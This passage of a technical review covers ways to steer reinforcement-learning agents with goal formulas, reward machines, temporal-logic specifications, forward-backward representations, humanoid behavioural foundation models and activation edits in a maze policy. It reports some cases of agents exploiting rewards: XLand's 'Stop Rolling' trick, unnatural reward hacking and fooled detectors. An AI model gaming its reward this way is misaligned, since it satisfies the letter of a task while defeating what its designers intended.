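| yes | yes | yes | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Apart from discounting, the return is the number of steps on which the goal holds. The agent is given its complete reward function but must judge from the image whether it is currently receiving any reward. Hubinger's side-channel agents, by contrast, see the reward but not the rule that determines it.

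XLand has about 200 relations, which allow more than 10¹⁸ possible goals with three options of three relations each. This is far too many for an agent to memorise a behaviour for each.

### How the network used the formula

One part of the network processes the images and stores information about what the agent has seen, without access to the goal. An attached classifier estimates which of the goal's relations are currently true. Another part encodes the goal and uses it to pick out the relevant information from memory. This part runs once for the whole goal and once for each option. Each run also estimates a return, which for an option is what the agent would earn by pursuing that option alone until the end of the game. If an option's estimate is higher than the whole goal's, the network switches to the internal state it computed for that option.

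This design reflects a fact about goals joined by "or":

V\*(A ∨ B) ≥ max(V\*(A), V\*(B))

where V\* is the return from the best possible play. If the best play earns 300 for A and 500 for B, it earns at least 500 for "A or B", because the player can ignore A. The trained agent's estimates respected this inequality about 90% of the time.

In the discussion of *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, the essay's author objects to the special treatment of "or". The objection is that the agent does not receive its goals in a language, because the network contains a separate copy of the goal-reading part for every option. The format is also awkward for some goals. "(A or B) and (C or D)" has to be written as four options ("A and C", "A and D", "B and C" and "B and D"), but the test goals had at most three options.

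### Varying the goals in training

A network trained on one fixed specification doesn't learn how to respond to a different one, so Stooke and colleagues generated new goals and worlds throughout training and kept the test goals out. Before using a task, they had the agent and a randomly acting player each play it ten times. They kept the task only if the agent seldom scored highly, the agent usually beat the random player, and the random player scored poorly. They trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous one.

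The first two generations of training used a different reward, called self reward-play. The agent earned reward for making its goal g true, then for making it false again, and so on. This encouraged it to explore, but the formula in its input was g throughout, so training had not yet taught the network to treat g as "keep this true". After these two generations, the best agent earned some reward in 91% of the test tasks but kept its goals true for too few steps to score well. From the third generation on, the reward matched the formula.

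### Results on goals the agents had not seen

The test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven different sets of companions, giving 11,746 tasks. Nobody knew the best possible score for each goal, so Stooke and colleagues compared the agent with the best mixture of agents they had already trained. A score can therefore exceed 100%. The final agent scored at least 82% of this reference on 90% of the goals, and its median score was 112%. It earned some reward in 95% of the tasks. The rest were impossible even for people, for instance because the agent had to make another player hold something.

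The agent counts as earning some reward if it is rewarded on just one step out of 900. On 42 hand-designed tasks, including hide and seek and capture the flag, it was rewarded on an average of 585 steps, which is at least 65% of the best possible score. The test goals were new combinations of familiar kinds of relation, so the results do not show how the agent would handle an unfamiliar kind.

Stooke and colleagues also tested steering directly. They picked 500 test tasks with a single relation as the goal and made the games 50% longer. They gave the agent one goal for the first third of each game, then replaced it with another. The goal had never changed during a game in training. The agent scored almost exactly as well on the new goal as it did when the researchers also wiped its memory at the switch. By Hubinger's distinction, this is a referenced goal. The evidence is better than for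 the robots, because most of the robots' new settings had appeared in training. However, the experiment covered only very simple goals, and the other player stood still.

The agent sometimes failed to use all of a longer formula. In XLand's version of rock-paper-scissors, a player can earn reward by holding a yellow, purple or black sphere, but an opponent's sphere can cancel the reward. Against an opponent that always went for yellow, holding purple would have earned reward immediately, and the agent's formula contained this information. The fourth-generation agent usually picked a sphere at random and earned nothing if it was black. The fifth-generation agent stole the yellow sphere, which also worked, but neither agent deliberately went for purple.

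### What the internal states contained

Stooke and colleagues recorded the network's activity over 30,000 games and sorted the patterns into clusters. They then tested whether a pattern's cluster alone was enough to predict, with at least 80% accuracy, whether some fact about the game was true. By this standard, the network represented whether it was in a rewarding state, although it never received its reward. It also represented the relations in the option it was pursuing, but not all the relations in the whole goal.

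Training had encouraged some of this. The classifier rewarded the network for tracking the relations in its goal. The training algorithm also pulled the policy's value estimate towards a second estimate, which did receive the previous step's reward. The clusters also do not show that this information controls what the agent does.

The estimates for each option have a clearer connection to behaviour, because the network uses them to choose between options. In one game the agent could meet its goal by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or by bringing it near a yellow sphere. At first it headed for the floor. About 2.5 seconds in, it saw the sphere, its estimate for that option jumped, and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead. The formula alone would not have shown which option the agent was pursuing.

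Agents can also develop habits that the formula doesn't specify. In one test, the agent could use either of two equally convenient spheres, one of which another player wanted. Later versions of the agent increasingly chose the sphere the other player didn't want, though the goal didn't require it and it didn't necessarily earn them more reward.

### Understanding a goal, or trying things until it holds

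In one hand-designed puzzle, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple cube without putting the black and yellow cubes near each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and kept reshuffling them. After about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement by chance, looked again, and stopped. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent generally falls back on experimenting like this when it does not know what to do.

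Critics argued that recognising success is the easy part, since an ordinary program can check whether a formula holds once it knows where the objects are. They thought the agent was much worse at working out in advance how to succeed. Others replied that learning which objects to try, when to resort to trial and error, and when to stop is itself difficult for such agents.

The puzzle is evidence that the agent used its goal. The agent did not observe its reward, so it could recognise the right arrangement only by comparing the scene with the formula. The puzzle is much weaker evidence that the agent planned, because an agent that keeps rearranging objects until the formula holds will eventually earn reward on many tasks.

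The most striking claim about the agents' planning was that they could use tools. They sometimes reached a high floor by making a ramp out of loose objects, although no training world had required this. *Did they or didn't they learn tool use* pointed out that DeepMind's videos show several successes, while DeepMind's paper reports a score of zero on a task that required the agent to climb using objects. This is probably because the agents could sometimes build one ramp but not several, which fits the failures that Stooke and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper. The agents also walked into chasms they could not get out of, apparently because no training world had contained a place where a player could get trapped.

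In a task called Stop Rolling, one agent exploited its formula. A sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward while the sphere is neither touching the floor at the bottom nor in the agent's grasp. The fourth-generation agent kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, earning reward while it fell. This satisfied the goal as written but didn't stop the sphere from rolling down. The fifth-generation agent pinned the sphere against a wall on the slope, as the designers had intended.

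Neither agent had trained on this task, so training could not have reinforced the trick for this particular goal. The agent may have found the loophole by reading the formula, or it may just have had a habit of picking things up and dropping them. The experiment did not include a version of the agent without the formula for comparison. As in other ordinary simulators, the agents could not tamper with their reward.

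### A successor with hidden rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced a successor called the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, and an expanded environment called XLand 2.0. The new environment adds production rules, which change objects when certain conditions hold. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touch. The designers can show the player all, some or none of these rules.

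If the goal is to hold a black pyramid and the world contains none, the formula describes the reward exactly but doesn't show how to make one. The agent has to find out by trial and error, which looked like a weakness in the cube puzzle but is necessary here. AdA can attempt the same task several times, and it keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, as the meta-RL agents of 2016 did.

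### Reward machines

An XLand formula rewards the agent only for the current state of the world, so it is hard to reward doing things in order, such as visiting one place and then another. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write the reward as a small automaton, which is always in one of a few states and moves between them when certain events occur. They argue there is little reason to hide the reward function from an agent, since a person has to program it anyway.

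Their running example is an office where an agent must fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations. The machine has two working states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (carrying coffee):

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | reaches the coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | steps on a decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | reaches the office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | steps on a decoration | end | 0 |

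After any other event, the machine stays in the same state and gives no reward. Formally, a labelling function L lists the events in each step, σ = L(s, a, s′). The machine then moves from u to δ_u(u, σ) and gives a reward of δ_r(u, σ). Arriving at the office earns 1 with coffee and 0 without it, so the policy needs the machine's state as an input as well as the agent's position, and takes the form π(a | s, u).

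A reward machine can describe sequences, alternatives, loops and prohibitions. It cannot count without limit, because it has only a fixed number of states.

### One experience for every machine state

Because the training algorithm has the machine's code, it can work out what a step would have earned in any machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call their method CRM, for counterfactual experiences for reward machines. Each time the agent moves from s to s′ by action a, the algorithm makes one training example for every machine state ū:

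(s, ū, a) → reward δ_r(ū, σ), next state (s′, δ_u(ū, σ))

The algorithm then updates its estimate q of each action's value. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the update is

q ← q + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best next q − q)

except that the next value counts as 0 if the task has ended.

Imagine that all estimates start at 0 and the agent wanders from the corridor into the office without any coffee.

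| Machine state | Reward | What happens to the machine | New estimate for entering the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (the real one) | 0 | stays in u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (imagined) | 1 | the task ends | 0.5 |

Ordinary Q-learning would use only the first row and learn that going to the office earns nothing. CRM also learns that going there would be worthwhile with coffee. If the agent later enters the same corridor square from one further away, still without coffee, CRM raises the estimate for that step under u₁ to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. In this way, the agent can learn the whole route to the office before it finds the coffee.

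RCRL similarly recomputes stored rewards under new weights. CRM can do this because the machine's state affects the reward but not what an action does to the environment. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, with tabular Q-learning, CRM still converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

They tested it on a simulated cheetah that had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty for effort. By the end of training, agents with CRM completed about 9 laps on average over 20 runs. DDPG, the algorithm CRM builds on, was given the machine's state but not the imagined experiences, and it was still no better than random after 30 million steps. A third method, which trains a separate small policy for each move between machine states, managed about 6 laps. Its cheetah ran at full speed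 to each point and overshot, because each small policy was trained without regard to what came next.

CRM helps less when the agent's experience in one machine state teaches it little about the others. In a second task, the cheetah had to pass a series of points and earned the reward of 1,000 only at the last point. The method with separate policies reached the end in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable. CRM also takes more computation, since it performs an update for every machine state.

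### Editing a formula and editing a machine

An XLand agent receives the formula itself, so a person can give the agent a new formula, and the agent may well act on it. With a reward machine in its original form, the training algorithm has access to the whole machine, but the policy receives only the machine's current state. If somebody edited the coffee task's reward machine after training to require mail instead of coffee, the policy would still receive u₀ at the start and would presumably still go for coffee.

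People can still steer such a policy by choosing among behaviours it has learned. Setting the machine to u₁ at the start should send the agent straight to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues also trained single networks on up to ten tasks at once, which gives an operator more behaviours to choose from. But the operator is still choosing from a list, as with RCRL's table of reward functions.

A reward machine is easier to read than an XLand formula in one respect, because only the machine has a current state that shows how far the task has progressed. But neither of them describes the policy, and reward weights don't either. A policy that has learned to run to the nearest coffee station and get stuck there would have the same reward machine as one that delivers the coffee every time.

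The words in a specification can also mislead a reader. In the office world, "coffee" is an event that occurs when the agent stands on a marked square. In a real building, the labelling function would be a detector, which an agent might fool as it could fool a camera with pictures of diamonds.

Toro Icarte and colleagues sometimes add extra rewards, computed from the machine, to speed up learning. In the coffee task, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent then receives 0.9 for stepping on a decoration before it has coffee. But it also receives 0.09 for every step it spends in u₀, and the discounted total for staying there forever is 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, so breaking a decoration is worth no more than wandering about forever. The best policy is still to deliver the coffee. Someone who read the individual rewards without working out their total would misjudge what the agent has reason to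 do.

### Following specifications they were not trained on

More recent work gives agents formal specifications of tasks that unfold over time and tests them on new ones. These specifications usually use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as F ("at some point") and G ("always") to ordinary logic. The coffee task becomes

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration

or "at some point get coffee, and at some point after that reach the office, and never step on a decoration". Software can translate such a formula into an automaton, so a person can edit the formula and let the software rebuild the machine. The policy then has to act on a machine it has never seen.

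*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) handles this with GenZ-LTL, which breaks a specification into subgoals that the policy pursues in turn. In the coffee task, the policy would try to reach the coffee while avoiding decorations, then try to reach the office while still avoiding them. A long new formula can therefore consist of short, familiar subgoals. The method aims to follow arbitrary LTL specifications without further training. Its tests include 16 complex formulas in two environments and measure how often the agent succeeds, how often it violates the specification, and how many steps it takes.

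An agent that pursues one subgoal at a time can make a later one impossible to reach. Suppose the nearest coffee station lies behind a door that locks once the agent has gone through, and another station stands next to the office. If the agent considers only the coffee, it could go through the door and never reach the office, although it could have completed the task by using the other station. *One Subgoal at a Time* acknowledges that its method can fail on a specification that a less greedy method could satisfy. The agent also usually cannot tell beforehand whether a specification can be satisfied unless it already knows how the environment works, so a person who edits the formula may not find out whether the agent can carry it out until it tries.

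*SpecRLBench* (2026) compares GenZ-LTL with four other methods on specifications similar to those in training and on different ones. Some methods give the policy the formula's grammatical structure, and others give it an equivalent automaton or a sequence of subgoals. In the benchmark, performance drops when an unseen specification leads to an automaton with a new structure or to a longer sequence of subgoals. XLand's agents adapted well to new goals, but those goals had at most three options, and the ones in the steering test had a single relation. Specifications that unfold over time can differ from the training examples in more ways, and a policy can misinterpret an unfamiliar one even though its meaning is precise to a human reader.

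Prohibitions cause a further problem for two of the five methods, GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL. Both use a threshold to decide when an action is too risky, and *SpecRLBench* reports that a suitable threshold may vary from one specification to another. An operator who added "never step on a decoration" to such an agent's formula might also have to retune the threshold before the agent reliably avoided decorations.

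## Agents given an entirely new reward function in operation

An XLand formula or a temporal logic specification can only combine conditions that the designers have already named. People may want a reward that nobody anticipated, such as a short program that gives a humanoid robot a point whenever its left wrist is above its head and it is walking backwards. Several methods can turn such a program into behaviour within seconds. They first learn which states different behaviours lead to, and only then use the reward.

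### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is a list of measurements of the step and w is a list of weights. The dot means that we multiply matching entries and add the results. Robot controllers with adjustable weights use the same kind of sum, but they have to train on many settings of w. Barreto and colleagues instead take a policy π and learn its *successor features*,

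ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features of successive steps. This is the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The value of the action is then

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

Since ψ does not depend on w, people can change the weights and get the new values by multiplication, with no further learning.

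Suppose a robot moves between three rooms in a row, A, B and C. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring room. The features record which room it ends the step in, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The robot has learned one policy that goes to A and stays there, and another that goes to C and stays there. If it starts in A and stays, its discounted total for A is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If it heads for C, it ends the first step in B and every later step in C, so its total is 1 for B and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 for C.

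| Plan from room A | Successor features (A, B, C) | Value if w = (1, 0, 3) | Value if w = (1, −2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Go to C and stay | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The robot should go to C under the first set of weights, but stay in A under the second, which penalises it for passing through B.

To choose an action, the agent evaluates every action under every policy it has stored, and takes the action with the highest value:

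π(s) = argmax over a of [ max over i of ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w ]

Barreto and colleagues prove that this does at least as well as every stored policy, apart from a loss proportional to the error in the value estimates. It can also do better. If only room B gives a reward, with w = (0, 1, 0), neither stored policy does well because neither stays in B. But a robot in B compares staying for one step before leaving, which is worth 1, with leaving immediately, which is worth at most 0.5. It stays, and because it repeats this comparison at every step, it never leaves.

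However, the agent looks only one step beyond its stored policies. Suppose B opened onto a side passage two rooms deep, with the only reward in the far room. Neither stored policy would continue to the far room, so every action in B would have a value of 0 and the robot would have no reason to enter the passage.

### Forward-backward representations

Barreto and colleagues' method also needs suitable features. One feature per room is enough for three rooms, but a robot in a continuous space would need infinitely many for people to be able to reward it for reaching any point. Touati and Ollivier (2021) make this criticism of an earlier method in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* and propose learning the features along with a family of policies.

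Their method trains two networks, each of which outputs a list of d numbers. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a vector z that selects a policy π_z. The backward network B takes a state that the agent might visit later. (In the original version it takes an action too.) Training adjusts them so that

F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ M(s′) / ρ(s′)

M(s′) is the discounted number of visits to s′ that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π_z. ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. The policy chooses the action that maximises F · z:

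π_z(s) = argmax over a of F(s, a, z) · z

This training uses no task reward. The algorithm repeatedly draws a random z and some recorded steps, then adjusts F and B so that the visits they predict before each step agree with those they predict after it.

When people later write a reward function r, they sample states from the training data, calculate r for each one, and compute

z = average of r(s) × B(s) over the sampled states

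They then give this z to the policy. This works because F · z is the average of F · B(s′) × r(s′), which equals the sum of M(s′) × r(s′) over all states. This sum is the agent's expected return under the new reward, so the policy maximises that return by maximising F · z.

In the three-room example, suppose the rooms are equally common in the data and B assigns them (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A reward of (1, −2, 3) gives z = (1/3, −2/3, 1). For staying in A, F is (6, 0, 0), which is the expected 2 visits divided by the room's one-third share of the data. For heading to C, F is (0, 3, 3). The dot products with z are 2 and 1, the same values as in the table. Here, however, F depends on z, so the agent has a policy trained for this reward and does not need to assemble one from two stored policies.

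People can also build z directly for simple requests. They use z = B(g) to send the agent to a state g, and subtract a multiple of B(s) for each state s it should avoid on the way. If they add B for two targets, the agent goes to the nearer one. Touati and Ollivier show examples of these requests in mazes and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where their agent reached chosen positions about as often as an algorithm designed for reaching goals.

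They prove that if F and B are exact, π_z is optimal for any bounded reward function. If F · B is wrong by ε on average, the agent loses at most 3ε times the largest possible return. With ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 3% of that return, but such accuracy is hard to achieve. The quantity that F · B has to match averages 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99, so an error of 0.01 is one part in ten thousand.

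Training is also circular, since F predicts the results of π_z while π_z depends on F. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a variant called one-step FB, which trains F and B on recorded steps that include the next recorded action. F therefore predicts where the recorded behaviour leads, and the algorithm uses F to derive a policy that takes z as input.

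### What a short vector leaves out

An exact solution may need as many dimensions as there are combinations of states and actions, which is impractical outside tiny environments. With fewer dimensions, some reward functions become indistinguishable.

Suppose the three-room robot's representation of the rooms has only two dimensions, with B(A) = (1, 0), B(B) = (½, ½) and B(C) = (0, 1). A reward of 1 in room B and nothing elsewhere gives z = (1/6, 1/6). A reward of ½ in each of A and C gives the same z, so the robot must behave the same way for both. A reward of 1 in A, −2 in B and 1 in C gives z = (0, 0), as if no reward had been specified.

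Touati and Ollivier expect their method to capture broad patterns in the reward and blur local detail. With 25 dimensions, their agent in a small maze often stopped right beside its goal. Compressing the reward function causes this mistake, so the agent can make it even if its reward function is perfectly written. This is another version of the R and R′ problem, but here the reward functions can differ on states the agent has visited many times.

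### Functional Reward Encoding

Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, use a learned encoder instead of a fixed averaging formula. Their method, FRE, trains on reward functions that a program generates at random:

1. The program draws a reward function. It may reward reaching a particular state, or it may be a random weighted sum of the state's measurements or a small neural network with random weights.
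2. It uses this function to score 32 states from recorded data. An encoder turns the 32 pairs of states and rewards into a vector z.
3. A decoder uses z to predict the reward in other states. The encoder and decoder train together until these predictions stop improving.
4. The researchers freeze the encoder and train a policy π(a | s, z) to earn the random rewards, using the same recorded data.

To give a functional reward encoding (FRE) agent a new reward function, people score 32 states with the function and run the encoder on them. FRE's policy trains explicitly on a wide range of reward functions, whereas a forward-backward (FB) agent trains on random vectors and never on the functions that people might write.

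Frans and colleagues compared the two methods on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Tasks | FRE | FB |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze (average of six kinds of task) | 52.8 | 25.8 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 66 | 3 |
| Two-legged walker, moving at a requested velocity | 34 | 64 |
| Cheetah, moving at a requested velocity | 20 | 51 |

FRE did better overall than FB, even though it received 32 scored states for each new reward and FB received 5,120. But the two methods also used different algorithms to train their policies, so the encoder may not explain the whole difference.

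FRE's weakness is that its designers have to choose the kinds of random reward function. Frans and colleagues admit that their choice is somewhat ad hoc. That choice may explain the poor results on velocity, since few of the random functions would have depended on velocity alone. Designers who expect to need control over speed can add random functions of velocity. Using all three kinds of random function gave a higher total score than using any one or two of them, even with the same amount of training.

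### A simulated humanoid

A humanoid body is a harder test because most random movements make it fall over. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with the ordinary FB method on a simulated humanoid. Agents trained with the ordinary method earned about 10% as much reward as agents trained for each task. They learned to get roughly upright but not to stay there. They explored only by adding random noise to their actions, which gave them little chance of learning useful behaviour.

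Their own model, Meta Motivo, also learns from 29 hours of recorded human motion. The recordings have no rewards or labels. The algorithm averages B over the frames of each recording to get a z for that motion, then trains a discriminator to distinguish the recorded frames from the states that π_z visits. The policy maximises

F(s, a, z) · z + α × Q(s, a, z)

where Q estimates how well the agent's future movements will pass as the recorded motion, and α sets how much this matters. In training, z comes partly from recordings, partly from individual states and partly from random draws.

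People now call such systems "behavioural foundation models", a name that *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) traces to earlier work on agents that imitate a demonstration immediately. Meta Motivo can do this too, and it also accepts a target pose or a reward function.

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested Meta Motivo on 45 reward functions, for behaviours such as walking in a given direction, crouching, and raising the hands to given heights. For comparison, they trained a separate agent from scratch for each reward with TD3, a standard RL algorithm, and kept the best of five runs. Meta Motivo earned 61% as much reward as these agents on average, and a larger version with 288 million parameters reached 72%. Calculating z and running a 300-step episode took the smaller model about 12 seconds. A planner that could search in the true simulator earned 17.8% more but needed at least 30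 minutes.

The averages combine very different results on individual tasks. Meta Motivo slightly outscored the specialist at standing with both hands low, but earned only 1% and 3% of the specialist's reward on two tasks that required it to rotate about one axis of its body. On rotation about another axis, it earned 80% and 73%. When the reward specified a middle height for both hands, the average was 33%, but results varied greatly between training runs. Some runs apparently learned the behaviour and others did not.

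The model also struggles with movements on the ground and others unlike the recordings. It receives information only about its own body, so no reward can make it go round an obstacle or pick something up. Models with 32 or 64 dimensions failed to learn some of the hardest behaviours, such as cartwheels and backflips. Performance improved up to about 256 dimensions but fell at 512, probably because the rest of the network was too small to train that many.

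### A real humanoid

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to the Unitree G1, a real humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained the policy in simulation with 40 recordings of human motion, each several minutes long. To prepare the policy for the real world, they varied the simulated robot's mass, friction and sensor noise, and let the policy use a short history of its observations. They also added fixed penalties for movements that could damage the robot.

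People then gave the robot reward functions for its velocity, the height of its wrists and the height of its hips. It walked, sat, crouched and raised its arms accordingly. Adding two reward functions together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. These real-world tests were demonstrations and did not measure how often the robot succeeded.

In simulation, Li and colleagues compared the deployable model with an idealised version that had complete information about its state and was trained without the random variations. The deployable model earned 25.86% less reward but was only 2.47% worse at following recorded motions. They attribute part of the drop in reward to rewards that the robot earns only in a few states. They also suspect that the random variations in training make it harder to calculate a good z.

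Each calculation of z uses a random sample of states, so the same reward function can produce different vectors. For one reward function, a few of these vectors led to very poor behaviour. For another, which specified only the height of the robot's wrists, different samples produced different ways of raising its arms. Li and colleagues present this variety as useful, but it also means that entering the same reward twice may not produce the same behaviour.

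### Why these agents can be steered

People can steer FB agents with reward functions the agents never trained on, even though their training includes no fixed task reward. By contrast, an agent that has only ever read one statement of its reward function has not learned to respond to others. Steering therefore depends on training a policy across many objectives rather than on giving it access to one particular reward function.

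FB training does involve rewards of a kind. As Li and colleagues explain, each z corresponds to a reward function

r_z(s) = z · C⁻¹B(s)

where C is the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ over the training data. Drawing a random z therefore amounts to drawing a random reward function, from a family that the network is itself learning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls FB "pseudo reward-free" because it still needs these task vectors during training.

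The ordinary FB method's failure on the humanoid shows that training on many objectives is not enough. The training also has to include the behaviour people will want. Meta Motivo needed recordings of human movement for this, and it did poorly on movements unlike those recordings, which suggests that the recordings limit what people can get by writing a new reward.

### Reading the vector

Li and colleagues describe their model's vectors as interpretable. Vectors for similar motions appeared close together in a two-dimensional plot, and a vector halfway between two others produced an intermediate movement. This helps users blend two behaviours, but it does not show what an unfamiliar vector will make the robot do. The individual numbers in a vector also have no names, unlike a robot controller's weights for speed or energy.

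The formula for r_z is a better way to read z because it translates the vector back into a reward for each state. In the two-dimensional version of the three-room example, a person who rewards only room B gets z = (1/6, 1/6). The formula turns this back into a reward of 1/3 in every room, so the person could see before the robot moved that the request for room B had been lost. FRE's decoder can also translate z back into rewards, and Frans and colleagues use it to map the reward that their encoder has captured in the maze.

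Even when the translation is correct, r_z leaves out part of what shaped the behaviour. Meta Motivo's policy was also trained to move like the people in the recordings, and BFM-Zero's was trained to avoid the fixed penalties as well. By the earlier definitions, the reward in z is a referenced goal, while moving like a person is closer to an internalised goal, which nobody can switch off by writing a different reward.

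People can also choose z by trial and error, but it may then no longer describe the task. Li and colleagues attached a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and gave it the vector for standing on one leg. The robot lost stability and hit something within 5 seconds. They then searched for a better vector, which kept the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. The new vector compensates for the weight, so anyone who translated it back into a reward could misread the intended task.

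### When the new reward is badly written

Most of the 45 reward functions for Meta Motivo don't fully specify the desired behavior. A reward for moving forward at a certain speed, for example, may not specify posture. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that, in the worst case, an agent can hack such a reward by moving very unnaturally. They showed 50 people videos of Meta Motivo and the TD3 specialists on each task. The specialists earned more reward, but the raters judged that both succeeded about equally often. The raters found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialists more human-like in 4%.

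The specialists did not receive their reward functions as an input, so reward access cannot explain their strange movements. Meta Motivo probably moved more naturally because it learned from recordings of human movement, not because it had access to the reward. The recordings supply assumptions about posture that the reward's writer forgot to include. These assumptions can also make unusual movements harder to produce when someone wants them, and they offer little protection when a mistaken reward favors an ordinary movement. For example, if someone reverses a sign and rewards walking backwards, the robot can walk backwards with a human gait.

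FB methods return a vector for any reward function, even one they cannot represent. In the two-dimensional example, a reward of (1, −2, 1) should give z = (0, 0). But a sample of ten states with four from A, three from B and three from C gives z = (0.1, 0), which favours room A even though the reward function treats A and C identically. Meta Motivo's designers say that users can safely rescale z to a standard length, because multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the best behaviour. Here, rescaling would hide that z was almost zero and came entirely from an uneven sample.

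Rare rewards cause a similar problem. If one state in 10,000 earns a reward, a random sample of 5,120 states has about a 60% chance of containing none of them, and z is then zero. Someone who knows which state they want can avoid this by setting z to B for that state. If they only have a program that recognises success, they would need to check that the sample contains some successes before giving z to the robot.

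## Steering a maze agent that was never shown its reward

All the agents described so far take a specification through an input that designers built in before training. Most trained networks have no such input. To redirect one without more training, people have to find and edit what it has learned about its goal. Researchers tried this on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze.

### A mouse with two goals

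Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agent, also trained 15 networks to solve mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. In training, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right *n* × *n* squares, with a different *n* for each network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studied the network with *n* = 5. An agent that always went to the corner square would often have missed the cheese, so training this network favored looking for it to some extent.

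The researchers then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. They looked at 5,239 mazes in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a "decision square". The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the others, it often headed for the corner and sometimes reached neither.

Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. These were the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance helped to predict the choice even after allowing for the number of steps, though it should not matter to a mouse that cannot walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has at least two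 goals and that nearby cheese activates one of them. Many of the mouse's choices remain unexplained.

### Finding the cheese inside the network

About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers called activations. Mini and colleagues compared plots of each channel for different cheese positions and found 11 channels whose pattern moved with the cheese.

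Activations can track the cheese's location without affecting what the mouse does. To check, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they locate the cheese, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly by representing where the cheese is, but they also carry some other information.

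Another measurement was less clear. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, replacing the channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the other maze was chosen at random and 0.88% when its cheese was in the same place. For 11 channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The differences may be small because most squares in a maze offer no real choice of route.

### Moving the target with one number

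Mini and colleagues then chose a square in the maze and set a single activation to 5.5 at the matching position in channel 55, one of these channels. In some mazes, the mouse ignored the real cheese and went to the chosen square.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn and calculated

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

where pᵢ is the probability that the mouse takes the i-th step of the shortest path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they made smaller edits to all 11 channels. These figures are typical probabilities per step, so they overstate how often the mouse follows the whole path. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time. It can recover from wrong moves, so it would arrive more often than that.

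The edits worked best in smaller mazes and near the route from the mouse's starting point at the bottom left to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese outside these 11 channels.

### Subtracting the cheese

The researchers also weakened the mouse's pull towards the cheese. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting point, and took the difference between the activations. They called this the cheese vector and subtracted it at every later step:

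new activations = current activations − (activations with cheese − activations without cheese)

When the mouse is at its starting point, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations for the maze without cheese. Once the mouse moves, the current activations change but the vector does not, so the subtraction only approximates removing the cheese. In tests on 100 mazes, the subtraction substantially reduced the probability that the mouse would head for the cheese at the decision square. The mouse often behaved as if the cheese were hidden, though in a few mazes it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

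Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more attracted to cheese. Adding a second vector, computed from a maze with an open path to the extreme top-right square, strengthened the mouse's attraction to that corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. Each vector therefore worked in only one direction, whereas reward weights are meant to work in both.

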